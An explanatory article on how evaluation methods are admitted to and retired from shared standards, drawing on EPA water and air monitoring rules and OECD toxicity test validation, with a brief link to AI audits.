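# How Evaluation Methods Are Admitted to and Retired from a Shared Standard

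## What does it mean to admit an evaluation method to a shared standard?

An evaluation method is a written procedure for examining something and producing a result. Examples include laboratory protocols, audit procedures and AI benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that developers use to score AI systems. A shared standard is the common requirement against which people judge the results. It specifies what the evaluator must measure and sets a pass mark, the value or condition that a result must meet. Admitting a method to the standard means deciding that results obtained with it count. From then on, a company can pass or fail based on those results, regardless of who invented the method.

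One example is the regulation of drinking water in the United States. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits the amount of various contaminants in tap water, and water suppliers must have samples tested. Whenever the agency orders suppliers to monitor a contaminant, it also specifies standard test procedures for it. It can then admit alternatives, including procedures that instrument makers have developed to sell their instruments. An instrument maker's procedure is a third-party method, meaning that its developer is neither the body that owns the standard nor the party being evaluated.

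### Four things that can change separately

The statement "this town's water meets the limit for cadmium" depends on what the laboratory measured, the pass mark, the method and the evaluator, which here is the laboratory itself. EPA (2010) put most of this into one table of its drinking-water rule. The row for cadmium gives a limit of 0.005 milligrams per litre and two measurement techniques, each with its detection limit, the smallest amount it can reliably detect. Separate provisions cover the laboratory.

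Arsenic in drinking water is a case where the pass mark changed. According to EPA's *Drinking Water Arsenic Rule History*, the agency replaced a limit of 50 parts per billion with one of 10 in January 2001, after proposing 5 and inviting comment on 3, 10 and 20. Suppliers had until 23 January 2006 to comply. A town whose water held 30 parts per billion went from passing to failing, though neither the water nor the reading had changed.

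EPA's *Expedited Approval of Alternative Test Procedures for the Analysis of Contaminants* (2025) admitted a new method for measuring the disinfectant chlorine without changing the limit on it. The method uses a sensor from the company e-sens that passes a current through the sample, and the size of the current indicates the chlorine concentration. Laboratories could already use a test based on colour, and the sensor gave them another way to measure the same thing.

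The list of things to measure can also grow while the methods stay the same. EPA published two procedures for measuring PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals, in 2019 and 2020. It issued the national drinking-water regulation for PFAS in April 2024 and named both procedures as acceptable. The evaluator can change too, since a supplier can send its samples to a different laboratory.

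The separation is not perfect, because changing one step of a method can change what it measures. One of the cyanide procedures in the 2010 table measures total cyanide if the laboratory uses an ultraviolet digester, but only "free" cyanide if it bypasses the digester. A pass mark can also rule out a method. A technique that cannot detect less than 20 parts per billion is adequate for a limit of 50 but useless for a limit of 10.

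The choice of method can even change the average used to judge compliance. For suppliers that tested more than once a year, EPA averaged the results over the year and counted any reading below the method's detection limit as zero. The detection limit for cadmium was 0.0001 milligrams per litre with a graphite furnace and 0.001 with a plasma instrument, so a concentration of 0.0005 would count as 0.0005 if measured with the furnace but as zero if measured with the plasma instrument. Two laboratories could therefore follow the rule exactly and report different averages for identical water, although this difference would seldom decide a case because 0.0005 is only a tenth of the legal limit.

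### Validation, accreditation, certification and recognition

People often call a test "approved" or "certified" without saying what was approved. These words can refer to four different decisions, usually made by different bodies. *Conformity assessment* (2020), published jointly by the international standards organisations ISO and IEC, provides the standard vocabulary.

Validating a method means showing by evidence that it is reliable and relevant for a stated use. ISO/IEC's broader definition covers many kinds of claims, but also ties validation to "a specific intended use or application". The developer normally produces the evidence, sometimes with help from independent laboratories, and the owner of the standard judges whether it is enough. For the chlorine sensor, three laboratories produced the evidence by testing three ground waters and three surface waters from six locations. EPA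 compared the sensor with the approved colour test and found the two equally effective.

The stated use matters because a method good enough for one purpose may not be good enough for another. In the same notice, EPA admitted an older version of one of its PFAS procedures, but only for the initial round of monitoring. A method's context of use is the purpose and conditions for which a body has accepted it.

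Accreditation is an authoritative body's formal recognition that an evaluating organisation is competent to carry out specified evaluations. ISO/IEC also require the organisation to work impartially and consistently. The accreditation body's authority may come from government, contracts or market acceptance.

American water regulators say "certified" where ISO/IEC would say "accredited". According to EPA's *Learn About Laboratory Certification for Drinking Water*, a laboratory needs certification from the agency or from its state. It must use approved methods, pass periodic on-site audits and, at least once a year, correctly analyse test samples for each method and each substance it wants to cover. A laboratory can therefore be certified to measure nickel by one technique but not by another.

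In the ISO/IEC sense, certification concerns the thing being evaluated. An independent body states that a product, process or person meets the requirements, as when a household water filter carries a testing organisation's mark. Certification bodies are often private. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, an outside consultant who acts for a company and under its control is not independent and is doing first-party work, as if the company had examined itself. The definitions cover who performs the evaluation, not who invented the method, so a fully independent laboratory may use a procedure that the manufacturer wrote.

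Regulatory recognition is a decision by a public authority that results from a method, or reports from an evaluator, count for a legal purpose. EPA's *Expedited Drinking Water Analytical Method Approval Requirements* sets three conditions for the agency's fast route:

- federal rules must already oblige suppliers to monitor the contaminant;
- the regulations must already list at least one method for it that came through the full rulemaking process;
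- the new method must be equally effective in determining the concentration.

The agency then publishes a notice, and the method becomes a lawful option.

Scientific standing does not guarantee recognition. *Standard Methods for the Examination of Water and Wastewater* is a long-established handbook of laboratory procedures. The drinking-water rules in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, accept its 20th edition for metals and other inorganic substances but bar four of the methods in it. A laboratory that used one of those four might get an accurate result, but the result would have no legal force.

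### An invented example of fragmentation

Once a regime accepts more than one method, it risks fragmentation, where results under nominally the same standard stop being comparable because the verdict depends on which accepted method the evaluator used. The following example is invented, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic.

Ten brands of bottled water contain some impurity, and the standard allows at most 50 units of it. The regulator accepts two methods of measuring it, and the newer one consistently gives results 6% higher than the older one.

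| Brand | Older method | Verdict | Newer method | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | pass | 31.8 | pass |
| B | 36 | pass | 38.2 | pass |
| C | 41 | pass | 43.5 | pass |
| D | 44 | pass | 46.6 | pass |
| E | 47 | pass | 49.8 | pass |
| F | 48 | pass | 50.9 | **fail** |
| G | 49 | pass | 51.9 | **fail** |
| H | 50 | pass | 53.0 | **fail** |
| I | 52 | fail | 55.1 | fail |
| J | 58 | fail | 61.5 | fail |

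Eight brands pass by the older method and five by the newer. Brands F, G and H fail only by the newer method, although their water is the same in both columns. If the limit is *L* and one method reads higher than the other by a fraction *b*, the verdict changes for every product whose lower reading is above *L*/(1 + *b*) and no higher than *L*. Here that means readings above 47.2 and up to 50. A gap of 12% would extend the range down to 44.6 and change the verdict for brand E as well. The harm depends on how many products are near the limit, and products made to meet a limit tend to end up close to it.

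The table doesn't show which method is right. If the newer one is, shops are selling three brands that exceed the limit. If the older one is, a regulator who relies on the newer method will ban three brands that meet the limit. The owners of F, G and H have an obvious reason to ask for the older method. Method shopping means choosing, from the accepted methods, the one expected to give the most favourable result, and it moves the pass mark. Brands tested by the older method face a limit equivalent to 53 on the newer method's scale, although nobody decided to set it there.

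When a high result is good, as in an examination, the advantage goes to the method that gives higher results. If the same ten products needed at least 50 to pass, F and G would fail under the older method and pass under the newer one.

A 6% difference is modest. On the yearly test samples, the drinking-water rules in the eCFR allow laboratories to miss the true value by 10% for fluoride and nitrate, 15% for nickel and 30% for mercury. A laboratory that read everything 6% high, and made no other error, would pass all of these checks. But these limits exist mainly to catch bad work. Scatter in both directions tends to even out over many samples, whereas a constant difference between two methods shifts every product's result in the same direction, so it can change which products pass even when each laboratory is performing well.

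### The life of a method

A method's career in a regime usually runs through six stages, and American water testing has examples of each.

**Proposal.** Someone submits a procedure and states what it is for. Developers of water tests can do this through EPA's Alternate Test Procedure Program.

During **validation**, the developer gathers evidence that the method works for that use. The company e-sens dated its written method and its validation report December 2023.

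**Acceptance** means that the owner of the standard, or a regulator, decides that results from the method will count. EPA admitted the chlorine sensor on 16 January 2025, about thirteen months after the date on the report.

**Monitoring.** Laboratories now use the method on real samples, and somebody has to check that it performs as well as it did in the validation study. The yearly test samples partly serve this purpose. They check the laboratories, but if competent laboratories kept failing with one method, people would start to suspect the method.

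Experience with a method leads to revisions, which may be small. The second version of EPA's PFAS procedure changed the handling of the "blank", the clean water that samplers carry into the field so that the laboratory can detect contamination picked up on the way. It also narrowed the choice of material for extracting the chemicals. After a revision, the body in charge has to decide whether laboratories may use both the old and new versions. EPA allowed both for the initial round of PFAS monitoring.

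A withdrawn method no longer counts under the standard. In a 2007 rule, EPA withdrew certain outdated methods for Clean Water Act testing, admitted new ones from vendors, and updated others. The agency had put the changes out for public comment in 2003 and 2004, so the process took about three years.

In practice, methods do not always follow this order. A substantially revised method goes back to validation, and a regulator may withdraw a method without revising it first.

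A regime can go wrong by continuing to require an outdated method. Laboratories then go on paying for a slow or insensitive procedure because no other is accepted, and when the pass mark tightens, they may be unable to measure down to it. EPA justifies its fast route for admitting methods as a way to give laboratories quicker access to new techniques and to cut monitoring costs.

The opposite error is to admit so many methods that results lose their common meaning. By January 2025, EPA's list of alternative methods included seven types of technique for measuring free chlorine. This need not cause harm if the methods agree, and EPA sensibly compares each new method with one already in the regulations. Without that fixed reference, a second method could be admitted because its results were within 6% of the first, and a third because its results were within 6% of the second. The third might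 then give results more than 12% above the first, even though each admission looked reasonable. But every safeguard of this kind requires more evidence and more time, which is how regimes come to freeze old methods.

The question is now pressing for AI because developers have promised outside audits while the methods for carrying them out remain unsettled. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six companies have agreed, under a voluntary accord with the White House, to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. Three months before that report, Krywko found in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard exists for what a rigorous audit involves. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took a similar view in its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025),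 where it planned a general framework but declined to prescribe particular methods because the field was changing too fast.

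## What must a new method prove before it is accepted?

The chlorine sensor only had to match an approved test that measured the same thing. It is harder to show that a toxicity test works, because it uses cells or animals to predict what a chemical will do to people or wildlife. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, has some of the most detailed rules for admitting such tests. It publishes Test Guidelines, the chemical testing methods its member countries have agreed on.

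### What acceptance buys

Test Guideline status is valuable because of Mutual Acceptance of Data, a decision the OECD's governing council made in 1981. Kovatch (2024), in *Updates to OECD Guidance Document 34 on Validation of new and updated Test Methods*, gives the principle as "Tested once, accepted everywhere". If a laboratory in one member country follows a Test Guideline and works under Good Laboratory Practice, every other member must accept its data. Good Laboratory Practice is a set of rules on record-keeping and quality checks that dates from the 1970s, when regulators discovered they had received fraudulent data. Some countries outside the OECD also adhere to the decision.

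The decision is legally binding but narrower than the slogan. It bars a country from making a company repeat a test by another method when a Test Guideline exists. Each country still chooses which tests to require and draws its own conclusions from them, so two regulators can read the same pesticide study and reach opposite decisions.

One decision therefore gives a method's developer access to every member country. A bad method would also spread that widely, which helps explain why the OECD asks for so much evidence.

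### Validation step by step

OECD's *Guidance Document on the Validation and International Acceptance of New or Updated Test Methods* (2005), usually called Guidance Document 34, requires a new method to be shown to be reliable and relevant. A reliable method gives the same result when repeated, in the same laboratory or a different one, and a relevant method gives regulators useful information about the effect of concern. The guidance grew out of a 1996 workshop in Solna, Sweden.

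In the first stage, **protocol development**, the developer writes down what the test is for, what it measures, why that measurement is relevant to the harm in question, and which kinds of chemicals it can handle. The protocol also needs a decision rule for classifying a chemical from the measurement, for example as "corrosive" or "not corrosive". This rule should be set early, because a developer who chose the cut-off after seeing the results could make a mediocre test look good. The OECD allows later changes to the rule if the people running the study document and justify them.

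The developer then checks **reproducibility within one laboratory** by repeating the test at different times and with different staff.

**Transfer** means that at least one outside laboratory tries the protocol. The OECD calls this early work prevalidation. It can lead to a full trial, to more development or to the end of the project. Occasionally the existing evidence is strong enough to skip the full trial and go straight to independent review. The OECD included prevalidation because tests that did well in the developer's laboratory, or on a narrow range of chemicals, had often done worse elsewhere.

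The full trial is normally a ring trial, in which several laboratories apply the same method to the same samples. Three or four laboratories are often enough. They receive the chemicals under code numbers, so that their staff don't know which ones should test positive. Since some chemicals may be dangerous, the organisers can send safety information in sealed envelopes. Staff may open an envelope only in an emergency, and the laboratory must explain in writing why each one was opened.

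The organisers measure **relevance and predictive capacity** by comparing the test's results with what scientists already know about the chemicals. Sensitivity is the share of harmful chemicals that the test identifies as harmful, and specificity is the share of harmless chemicals that it identifies as harmless.

Suppose a trial includes 20 chemicals known to burn skin and 30 known not to. The test flags 18 of the 20, so its sensitivity is 90%. It clears 24 of the 30, so its specificity is 80%. Now suppose companies use the test on 1,000 new chemicals, of which 50 burn skin. At the same rates, it will flag 45 of those 50, but also 190 of the 950 harmless ones. Only 45 of the 235 flagged chemicals, or 19%, are harmful, compared with 18 of 24, or 75%, in the trial. The percentage drops because harmful chemicals are much rarer in ordinary use than they were in the trial. A test like this might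 be good for deciding which chemicals to examine further, but poor as the sole ground for a ban.

The next step is **independent review**. The reviewers should have had no substantial part in developing or validating the method and should have nothing to gain from the outcome. They don't have to agree, but their report should describe any dissent.

**Adoption** is up to the member countries. Their national coordinators comment on a draft guideline, sometimes in three rounds, before approving it. Kovatch's estimates for the separate stages add up to between three and eight years. ICAPO (2026), which represents animal-protection groups at the OECD, says a project typically spends one to three years on the OECD's work plan, but that excludes the work done before it joins the plan. Some projects take far longer. A field test on earthworms joined the plan in 2013, and in July 2024 the OECD (2024)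 gave 2025 as the earliest date for its adoption.

### The MCF-7 failure

MCF-7 cells come from a human breast cancer and multiply when exposed to the hormone oestrogen. The company CertiChem used this response to develop a test for chemicals that interfere with the hormone. A chemical that makes the cells multiply may be mimicking oestrogen, and one that stops oestrogen from making them multiply may be blocking it. Validation centres in the United States, Japan and Korea organised a trial of the test in three laboratories, one of them CertiChem's own.

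The American centre, NICEATM, evaluates alternatives to animal tests for the US government. NICEATM's *Draft Validation Study Report* (2012) gives these results:

| | CertiChem | Hiyoshi (Japan) | Korea Food and Drug Administration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mimics: correct verdicts | 17 of 17 | 16 of 17 | 15 of 17 |
| Mimics: same verdict on repeating | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Blockers: correct verdicts | 13 of 13 | 9 of 13 | 8 of 13 |
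| Blockers: same verdict on repeating | 8 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 11 of 12 |

The method looked excellent when CertiChem ran it, but the three laboratories agreed on only 19 of 26 chemicals in the test for mimics and 14 of 26 in the test for blockers. The Korean laboratory's results for blockers also show that repeatability isn't enough, because it nearly always got the same answer twice but was wrong about five of 13 chemicals.

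The organisers ended the study because the laboratories could not reproduce each other's results. According to Harrill (2025), in *International harmonization of test method validation*, the study cost more than $4 million and ran from 2004 to 2011, although NICEATM's *Pre-Screen Evaluation* (2006) records that CertiChem nominated the method in June 2005. Harrill, a toxicologist at the EPA, attributes the failure to a "relatively minor" difference in procedure. The laboratories' results disagreed even though CertiChem had supplied the other two with the cells and the serum to grow them in.

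CertiChem's data continued to look good. In *A robotic MCF-7:WS8 cell proliferation assay*, Casey, Yang and colleagues used them to argue that the test was at least as accurate as methods the EPA and the OECD had already accepted. Casey worked at NICEATM, and the other five authors had all worked for CertiChem or owned stock in it. The test may well have been that accurate in CertiChem's laboratory. But under Mutual Acceptance of Data, a regulator has to accept results from any laboratory that follows the guideline properly, so the method has to work in other laboratories too.

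### Checking readiness first

Most validations cost much less than this one. Harrill gives an average of $300,000 to $500,000, which laboratories cover from grants, partnerships with government and their own funds. Even so, the money is hard to find, and projects stall when key staff leave or customs rules hold up samples. Screening out weak methods before paying for a full trial therefore makes sense.

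Guidance Document 34 already requires some evidence at that point. Before a ring trial starts, the developer should have a defined test, a decision rule, a detailed protocol, evidence of reproducibility in one laboratory and a first assessment of transfer to others. The readiness criteria that Harrill describes would turn this short list into a fuller file, which grows as the method advances. The file for a laboratory test would record:

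- how a regulator would use the result, and the biology that supports this use;
- which steps of the procedure are critical, how much they can vary and what could interfere with the reading;
- how the laboratory collects, stores and analyses its data;
- results from repeated runs in the developer's laboratory;
- what happened when at least one other laboratory tried the protocol, including any changes it needed;
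- whether an independent party audited the data.

Computer models have their own template, which covers the algorithm, the training data and the software version. Even without a score, the file could help a validation body decide which methods deserve an expensive trial and help a developer see what was missing. The item on critical steps might have helped most with MCF-7, because it requires the developer to look for small differences in procedure that change the result. Somebody else still has to try the protocol, because the developer could miss a difference that nobody thought to vary.

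The criteria are part of a revision of Guidance Document 34 that began in 2023. The revision will also cover "defined approaches", which combine the results of several tests by a fixed rule, and give more practical advice on training laboratories before a transfer. *Update to OECD Guidance Document 34 on the validation of methods* (2026), a conference programme from the European Society of Toxicology In Vitro (ESTIV), gives 2027 as the expected completion date. The OECD's web page for the guidance still showed no revised edition in late November 2026, so the 2005 text remains current.

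### An easier way in for similar methods

Once the OECD has accepted one method, it can accept a similar one with less evidence. The similar method must meet performance standards, which the OECD bases on the validated method. It must have the essential features listed in the standards and achieve the required accuracy and reliability on a minimum list of reference chemicals. Toxicologists call these similar methods "me-too" tests and the shorter process "catch-up validation".

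The reference chemicals should cover the range from strong effects to none, and they should have given consistent results both in the validated method and in the older test or species it was checked against. The new method is then compared with the original evidence as well as with the validated method. A developer may test extra chemicals, but not ones it used to develop the method, since those would make the method look better than it is. Because the list is public, a developer could also tune a test until it gets the listed chemicals right. Independent review of the new method, which the OECD still requires, gives some protection against this.

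Additions of this kind are now routine. According to the OECD bulletin *Test Guidelines* (2021), national coordinators approved adding a skin-irritation test called KeraSkin to a guideline that already covered very similar tests on reconstructed human skin. *OECD Releases 2026 Test Guideline Updates* (Slankster-Schmierer, 2026) reports that another guideline now includes a KeraSkin test for chemicals that become harmful in light, and that a guideline on skin allergy now includes two more tests.

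Performance standards also give the OECD a way to handle proprietary methods. In Guidance Document 34, the OECD declined to write guidelines that require a unique patented instrument or process, because it wanted every laboratory to be able to use a guideline and did not want to give one company a monopoly. It suggested describing the method in general terms, naming the patented version as the one that was validated, and publishing performance standards that competitors could meet with their own versions.

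Reviewers also can't judge a method if its owner hides part of it. In April 2021 the national coordinators agreed a policy on disclosing confidential information about protected elements of candidate guidelines, so that reviewers could examine the supporting data while the developer arranged another form of protection. The revised guidance will refer to principles on how owners should make protected elements available. Commercial methods can be accepted, and the guidelines adopted in 2026 include one for ToxTracker, a branded test for damage to genes.

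### Are ring trials worth the delay?

Critics regard ring trials as a bottleneck, and some would make them optional. The OECD's revision group has taken up a milder form of this complaint. According to Kovatch, its questions include whether a trial always needs three or more laboratories and a large set of chemicals, and whether it makes sense to study a method's transfer between laboratories both before and during the main validation. Some new technologies are also hard to move to another laboratory because they need rare equipment or skills.

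Defenders reply that the trials uncover faults that nobody would find otherwise. Laboratories have failed to reproduce a test because cells stopped responding properly after the move, because a shipment arrived late, or because plastic dishes from the same manufacturer differed between regions, which a developer working alone with one batch would have no reason to suspect.

The record of delays also supports the defenders of ring trials, because for three tests the trial took less time than the delay that followed. A skin-allergy test called KeratinoSens finished its ring trial in less than a year, in early 2010, but the OECD did not adopt it until 2015. A test on fish gill cells needed less than two years of laboratory work, which ended in 2016, but was not adopted until 2021. According to the OECD, 37 laboratories in 15 countries took part in the 1998 and 1999 ring trial of a test that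 measures how chemicals slow the growth of duckweed, a small floating plant. Member countries then argued about what to measure and how to analyse it, and their experts reached agreement only after a meeting in October 2003.

From the spread of results in the duckweed trial, the organisers also worked out that a competent laboratory's reading for a standard poison, potassium dichromate, should fall between 0.6 and 7.2 milligrams per litre. A laboratory that later gets a reading outside this range knows that something is wrong. But the top of the range is twelve times the bottom, so reproducibility in biology can be far looser than the 6% gap in the bottled-water example.

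Ring trials could still be smaller. Trials of skin and eye tests that gave only a yes or no sometimes sent 24 chemicals to each laboratory, because each result carried little information. The gill-cell trial recorded the concentration at which each chemical harmed the cells, and needed only six chemicals in five laboratories. Harrill reports that some transfer studies now use only two or three laboratories. The MCF-7 trial was useful because it kept an unreliable method out, but a small transfer study with close checks of each step might have found the problem years earlier and at a fraction of the cost.

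### When the older method is wrong

All of these comparisons assume that the right answer is known. For effects on human health, the best evidence would come from people, but there isn't much of it. Accidents, workplace exposure and occasional volunteer studies show that certain chemicals are harmful but rarely that a chemical is harmless, so they can't be used to calculate specificity. When human data are lacking, Guidance Document 34 makes animal data the default reference.

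If a new method is judged by its agreement with the animal test, it is marked wrong whenever it is right and the animal test is wrong. Suppose the animal test gives the correct yes-or-no result for 85% of chemicals. A perfect method would agree with it only 85% of the time. A method that is right for 95% of chemicals, and whose errors are unrelated to the animal test's, would agree with it 81.5% of the time, when both are right (0.95 × 0.85) or both are wrong (0.05 × 0.15). A method that reproduced every error of the animal test would agree with it 100% of the time. A regulator that required 90% agreement would therefore reject the two more accurate methods and accept the one that reproduced the animal test's errors.

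The OECD acknowledges that regulators accepted many older tests because of their long use, without validation by present-day criteria, and that some of these tests are now the standard for judging new ones.

Trial organisers can remove many of the reference's errors by choosing chemicals for which the older evidence is clear, but this also removes the doubtful cases, where a better method would have had the best chance to show an improvement. The OECD also lets a developer show a link to effects in the species of concern instead of a link to the existing test. That is easier in ecology, where laboratories can often test the kind of organism they want to protect. The duckweed trial had no reference method, and its organisers concentrated on whether laboratories could reproduce the results.

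For tests that detect one biological step, such as a chemical switching on a hormone receptor, a ring trial can establish reliability, while the argument for relevance is based on what biologists know about that step. This avoids marking a method down for the faults of an animal test, but regulators have to trust a biological argument instead of a score. The OECD recommends periodic review when reliability is established but relevance is only partly assessed, which resembles the provisional acceptance that some other regimes use. A reference test can also be withdrawn, as Test Guideline 401, the old animal test for poisoning by mouth, eventually was.

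### Acceptance for one stated use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) qualifies drug development tools only for a stated context of use. These tools include biomarkers, which are measurable signs of a disease or of a drug's effect, and questionnaires that record patients' symptoms. For example, a blood marker might qualify as a way to choose patients for a trial of a kidney drug. Any company could then use it for that purpose without justifying it again. A company that wanted to use the same marker as evidence that the drug worked would need to make a new case, even though the blood test and its accuracy were unchanged.

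The OECD also ties validity to a purpose, but a Test Guideline leaves more decisions to each country. It describes what a test can detect and where its limits lie, and the country decides how to use the result. This lets a single guideline serve many regulators with different laws, but it also makes it easier for a regulator to rely on a result for something the validation never examined. The FDA's approach reduces that risk but requires a new application for each new use, and a qualification binds no regulator outside the United States.

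## How can different methods count as the same measurement?

Toxicologists often judge a new test against an older one that may be wrong. In air monitoring, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) avoids much of this problem by defining the results of one method, the reference method, as correct. EPA accepts another method as equivalent if its results agree with those of the reference method within set limits.

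EPA's rules for PM2.5, airborne particles up to about 2.5 thousandths of a millimetre across, show how different methods can count as the same measurement and how this can fail. In the reference method, a pump draws air through a filter for 24 hours. A laboratory weighs the filter before and after, then calculates the concentration from the gain in weight, in micrograms per cubic metre of air (µg/m³). The legal definition in eCFR's *Ambient Air Monitoring Reference and Equivalent Methods* (2026) covers particles "as measured by" this method or an accepted equivalent. Any material that evaporates from the filter before weighing is therefore left out of the legal quantity too.

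Staff have to change and weigh the filters, and each filter gives only one figure for a whole day. Air agencies also want instruments that report every hour, so they can warn people about smoke while it is still in the air. Manufacturers develop these instruments and apply to EPA to have them designated as equivalent methods.

### The side-by-side test

The admission rules are in Part 53 of Title 40 of the federal regulations. The manufacturer of a continuous monitor has to run it next to reference samplers at four sites:

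| Site | Conditions | Season |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles basin or California's Central Valley | high PM2.5, nitrates and particles that evaporate easily | winter and summer |
| Western city such as Denver | cold, high altitude, wind and dust | winter |
| Midwestern city | large temperature swings, high nitrates | winter |
| Northeastern or mid-Atlantic city | high sulphates and humidity | summer |

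Three reference samplers and three of the new monitors stand at each site, no more than four metres apart, so that they sample the same air. Each season's campaign needs at least 23 valid days, for a total of at least 115 across all campaigns. Every site must have at least three days above 15 µg/m³ and three below. The manufacturer may collect data on more days but must submit every valid day, so it can't drop unfavourable results.

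The monitor has to pass several checks at each site separately. One is precision, which is how closely identical instruments agree with each other. The new monitors may scatter by up to 15% and the reference samplers by up to 10%. If the reference samplers exceed 10%, the manufacturer has to improve its filter work before continuing.

To compare the two methods, the manufacturer plots each day as a point, with the reference result on the horizontal axis and the new monitor's result on the vertical axis, and fits a straight line. A perfect monitor would give a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. EPA accepts a slope *s* between 0.90 and 1.10 and an intercept between −2.0 and +2.0 µg/m³, but it also narrows the range for the intercept according to the slope:

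15.05 − 17.32*s* ≤ intercept ≤ 15.05 − 13.20*s*

The formula restricts how far the new monitor's readings can differ from the filter's near the annual limit, which was 15 µg/m³ when EPA wrote the test in 2006. When the filter shows 13.20, the monitor may not show more than 15.05, which is about 14% too high. When the filter shows 17.32, the monitor may not show less than 15.05, which is about 13% too low.

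The last check is correlation, which measures how closely the points follow the line. The minimum is 0.93 if concentrations varied little during the test and rises to 0.95 if they varied a lot. Correlation can't detect a constant percentage error. A monitor that read exactly 20% high every day would have a perfect correlation of 1, and the error would show only in the slope.

Suppose a manufacturer submits these invented results:

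| Site | Slope | Intercept | Permitted intercept | Correlation | Minimum | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 1.05 | 0.60 | −2.00 to 1.19 | 0.97 | 0.95 | pass |
| Western | 0.96 | 1.40 | −1.58 to 2.00 | 0.95 | 0.94 | pass |
| Midwestern | 1.02 | −0.50 | −2.00 to 1.59 | 0.94 | 0.93 | pass |
| Northeastern | 1.08 | 1.10 | −2.00 to 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.95 | **fail** |

The monitor fails in the Northeast even though its correlation is better there than at the other three sites. Its slope and intercept would each be acceptable alone, but together they produce a reading of 15.4 when the filter shows 13.2. Because a monitor must pass at every site, this one failure is enough for the application to be rejected.

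The test is looser at low concentrations. A monitor with a slope of 0.98 and an intercept of 2.0 passes, yet it shows 10.8 when the filter shows 9.0, an error of 20%. This became more important in 2024, when EPA lowered the annual limit to 9.0 µg/m³.

EPA adds successful monitors to a public list, and agencies may then use them to judge whether an area meets the limit. Agencies must follow the manufacturer's manual, because changing the instrument can void its designation. EPA continues to add monitors, including an optical PM2.5 monitor from the company Met One on 15 July 2026, according to its *List of Designated Reference and Equivalent Methods* (2026).

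### The Teledyne T640

The T640, made by Teledyne, is also optical. It shines light on particles and estimates their mass from the light they scatter. The estimate depends on assumptions about how particles scatter light, and smoke or absorbed water can make those assumptions inaccurate. The filter method doesn't need them because the laboratory weighs the particles directly.

According to *Supplemental Information on the EPA's Update of PM2.5 Data* (EPA, 2024), the agency announced the designation of the T640 and a variant, the T640X, in July 2016. States reported data from about 30 of these monitors in 2017 and about 400 in 2023. Users liked their low maintenance, hourly data and close agreement between T640 units.

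Agencies that kept a filter sampler beside a T640 noticed early on that the T640 read higher, usually by about 20% and by more in wildfire smoke. EPA auditors, who take portable filter samplers around the country, found a smaller gap in the same direction. Agencies continued to install the T640 despite these differences.

*Evaluation of Fine Particulate Matter (PM2.5) Concentrations* (Khan, Emerson and Mentz, 2024) compared monitors with neighbouring filter samplers using data from 2019 to 2022. In 140 comparisons, the T640 and T640X had a median ratio to the filter of 1.20, and half of the ratios lay between 1.15 and 1.25. Met One's monitors, which measure how much a layer of dust blocks beta radiation, had a median of 0.98, with half between 0.91 and 1.06. The T640 ratios varied less but were consistently too high, which made a correction by formula look feasible.

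In March 2022 EPA's scientific advisers urged the agency to reduce the gap. They suggested letting states develop their own correction factors, or tightening the entry test. Meanwhile, Teledyne compared its monitors with filter samplers in the states' networks and applied to EPA for approval to modify their design. EPA approved the modification in April 2023, and Teledyne released it in June as a software update.

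### A correction that depends on temperature

Teledyne found that its monitors overread more in cold weather, with the change at about 20 °C. Georgia EPD (2026), the state's environmental agency, gives the resulting formula. At or below 20 °C, the software multiplies readings up to 10 µg/m³ by 0.813233 and subtracts 1.861 from higher ones. Above 20 °C, it multiplies readings up to 5 µg/m³ by the same factor and subtracts 0.925 from higher ones. It has these effects:

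| Original reading | Corrected, 20 °C or colder | Corrected, warmer than 20 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.3 (−19%) | 3.3 (−19%) |
| 8 | 6.5 (−19%) | 7.1 (−12%) |
| 12 | 10.1 (−16%) | 11.1 (−8%) |
| 40 | 38.1 (−5%) | 39.1 (−2%) |

The correction removes about a fifth of a low reading but hardly changes a high one. If a T640 reads 20% high on a cold, smoky day, it displays 36 when the filter would show 30. The formula lowers the 36 to 34.1, which is still 14% too high.

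The software update fixed only new data. EPA judges areas by three-year averages, so old readings would have kept affecting legal decisions for years. In February 2024 it proposed applying the formula to all T640 data back to 2017, and in May 2024 it did so. EPA used the smaller, warm-weather correction where it had no temperature record from the site or a paired weather station.

EPA also kept the raw readings, which remain public. EPA's *Quick Reference Guide to T640/T640X Data* (2024) lists separate codes for raw readings, readings corrected by the instrument and readings corrected later by EPA. EPA normally leaves out the raw readings when it judges whether an area meets the limit, but a state could ask to keep using them for a particular site if it could show that they agreed better with the reference method there.

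### What the states objected to

EPA received 25 comments on the proposal, most of them supportive but with reservations, and answered them in its *Summary of and Responses to Public Comments* (EPA, 2024). The most common complaint was that Teledyne had kept the formula secret. Georgia called it a "black box" and argued that it was wrong to revise legal evidence with a calculation that the affected states couldn't check. EPA passed the complaint on and Teledyne agreed to publish the formula, but EPA didn't post it until 13 May 2024, about two months after the comment period closed.

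Other commenters said a single national correction ignored local conditions. EPA replied that the change in bias at 20 °C appeared across monitor locations, that the correction improved agreement at many more sites than before, and that states with unusual sites could opt out. Three commenters said EPA had no power to alter data that states had already certified as final. EPA answered that no rule forbade it and that anyone could still challenge the use of the corrected data in a particular decision. The agency conceded that revising so much old data at once was unusual and that the correction "may be overdue".

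Some commenters suggested that the filters were reading low. EPA declined to consider this because a complaint about the reference method has to go through a separate procedure for proposing a new reference method. That is consistent with the system's design, but it did not settle how much of the gap came from the filters.

### How well the correction worked

Georgia later compared corrected T640 readings with filter results across the country, using 68,096 pairs of daily readings from 217 sites between 2018 and 2023. The NR3 Coalition, an industry group, summarizes this work in its *Request for Correction under the Information Quality Act* (2026) and puts the average remaining bias at 6.4%. At 68 sites, or 31%, the bias exceeded 10%, EPA's goal for the maximum. The correction had therefore removed most of the average error but left a serious error at many sites. Within Georgia the remaining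 bias averaged 9.6%, and Texas found biases between 8% and 37% at six sites.

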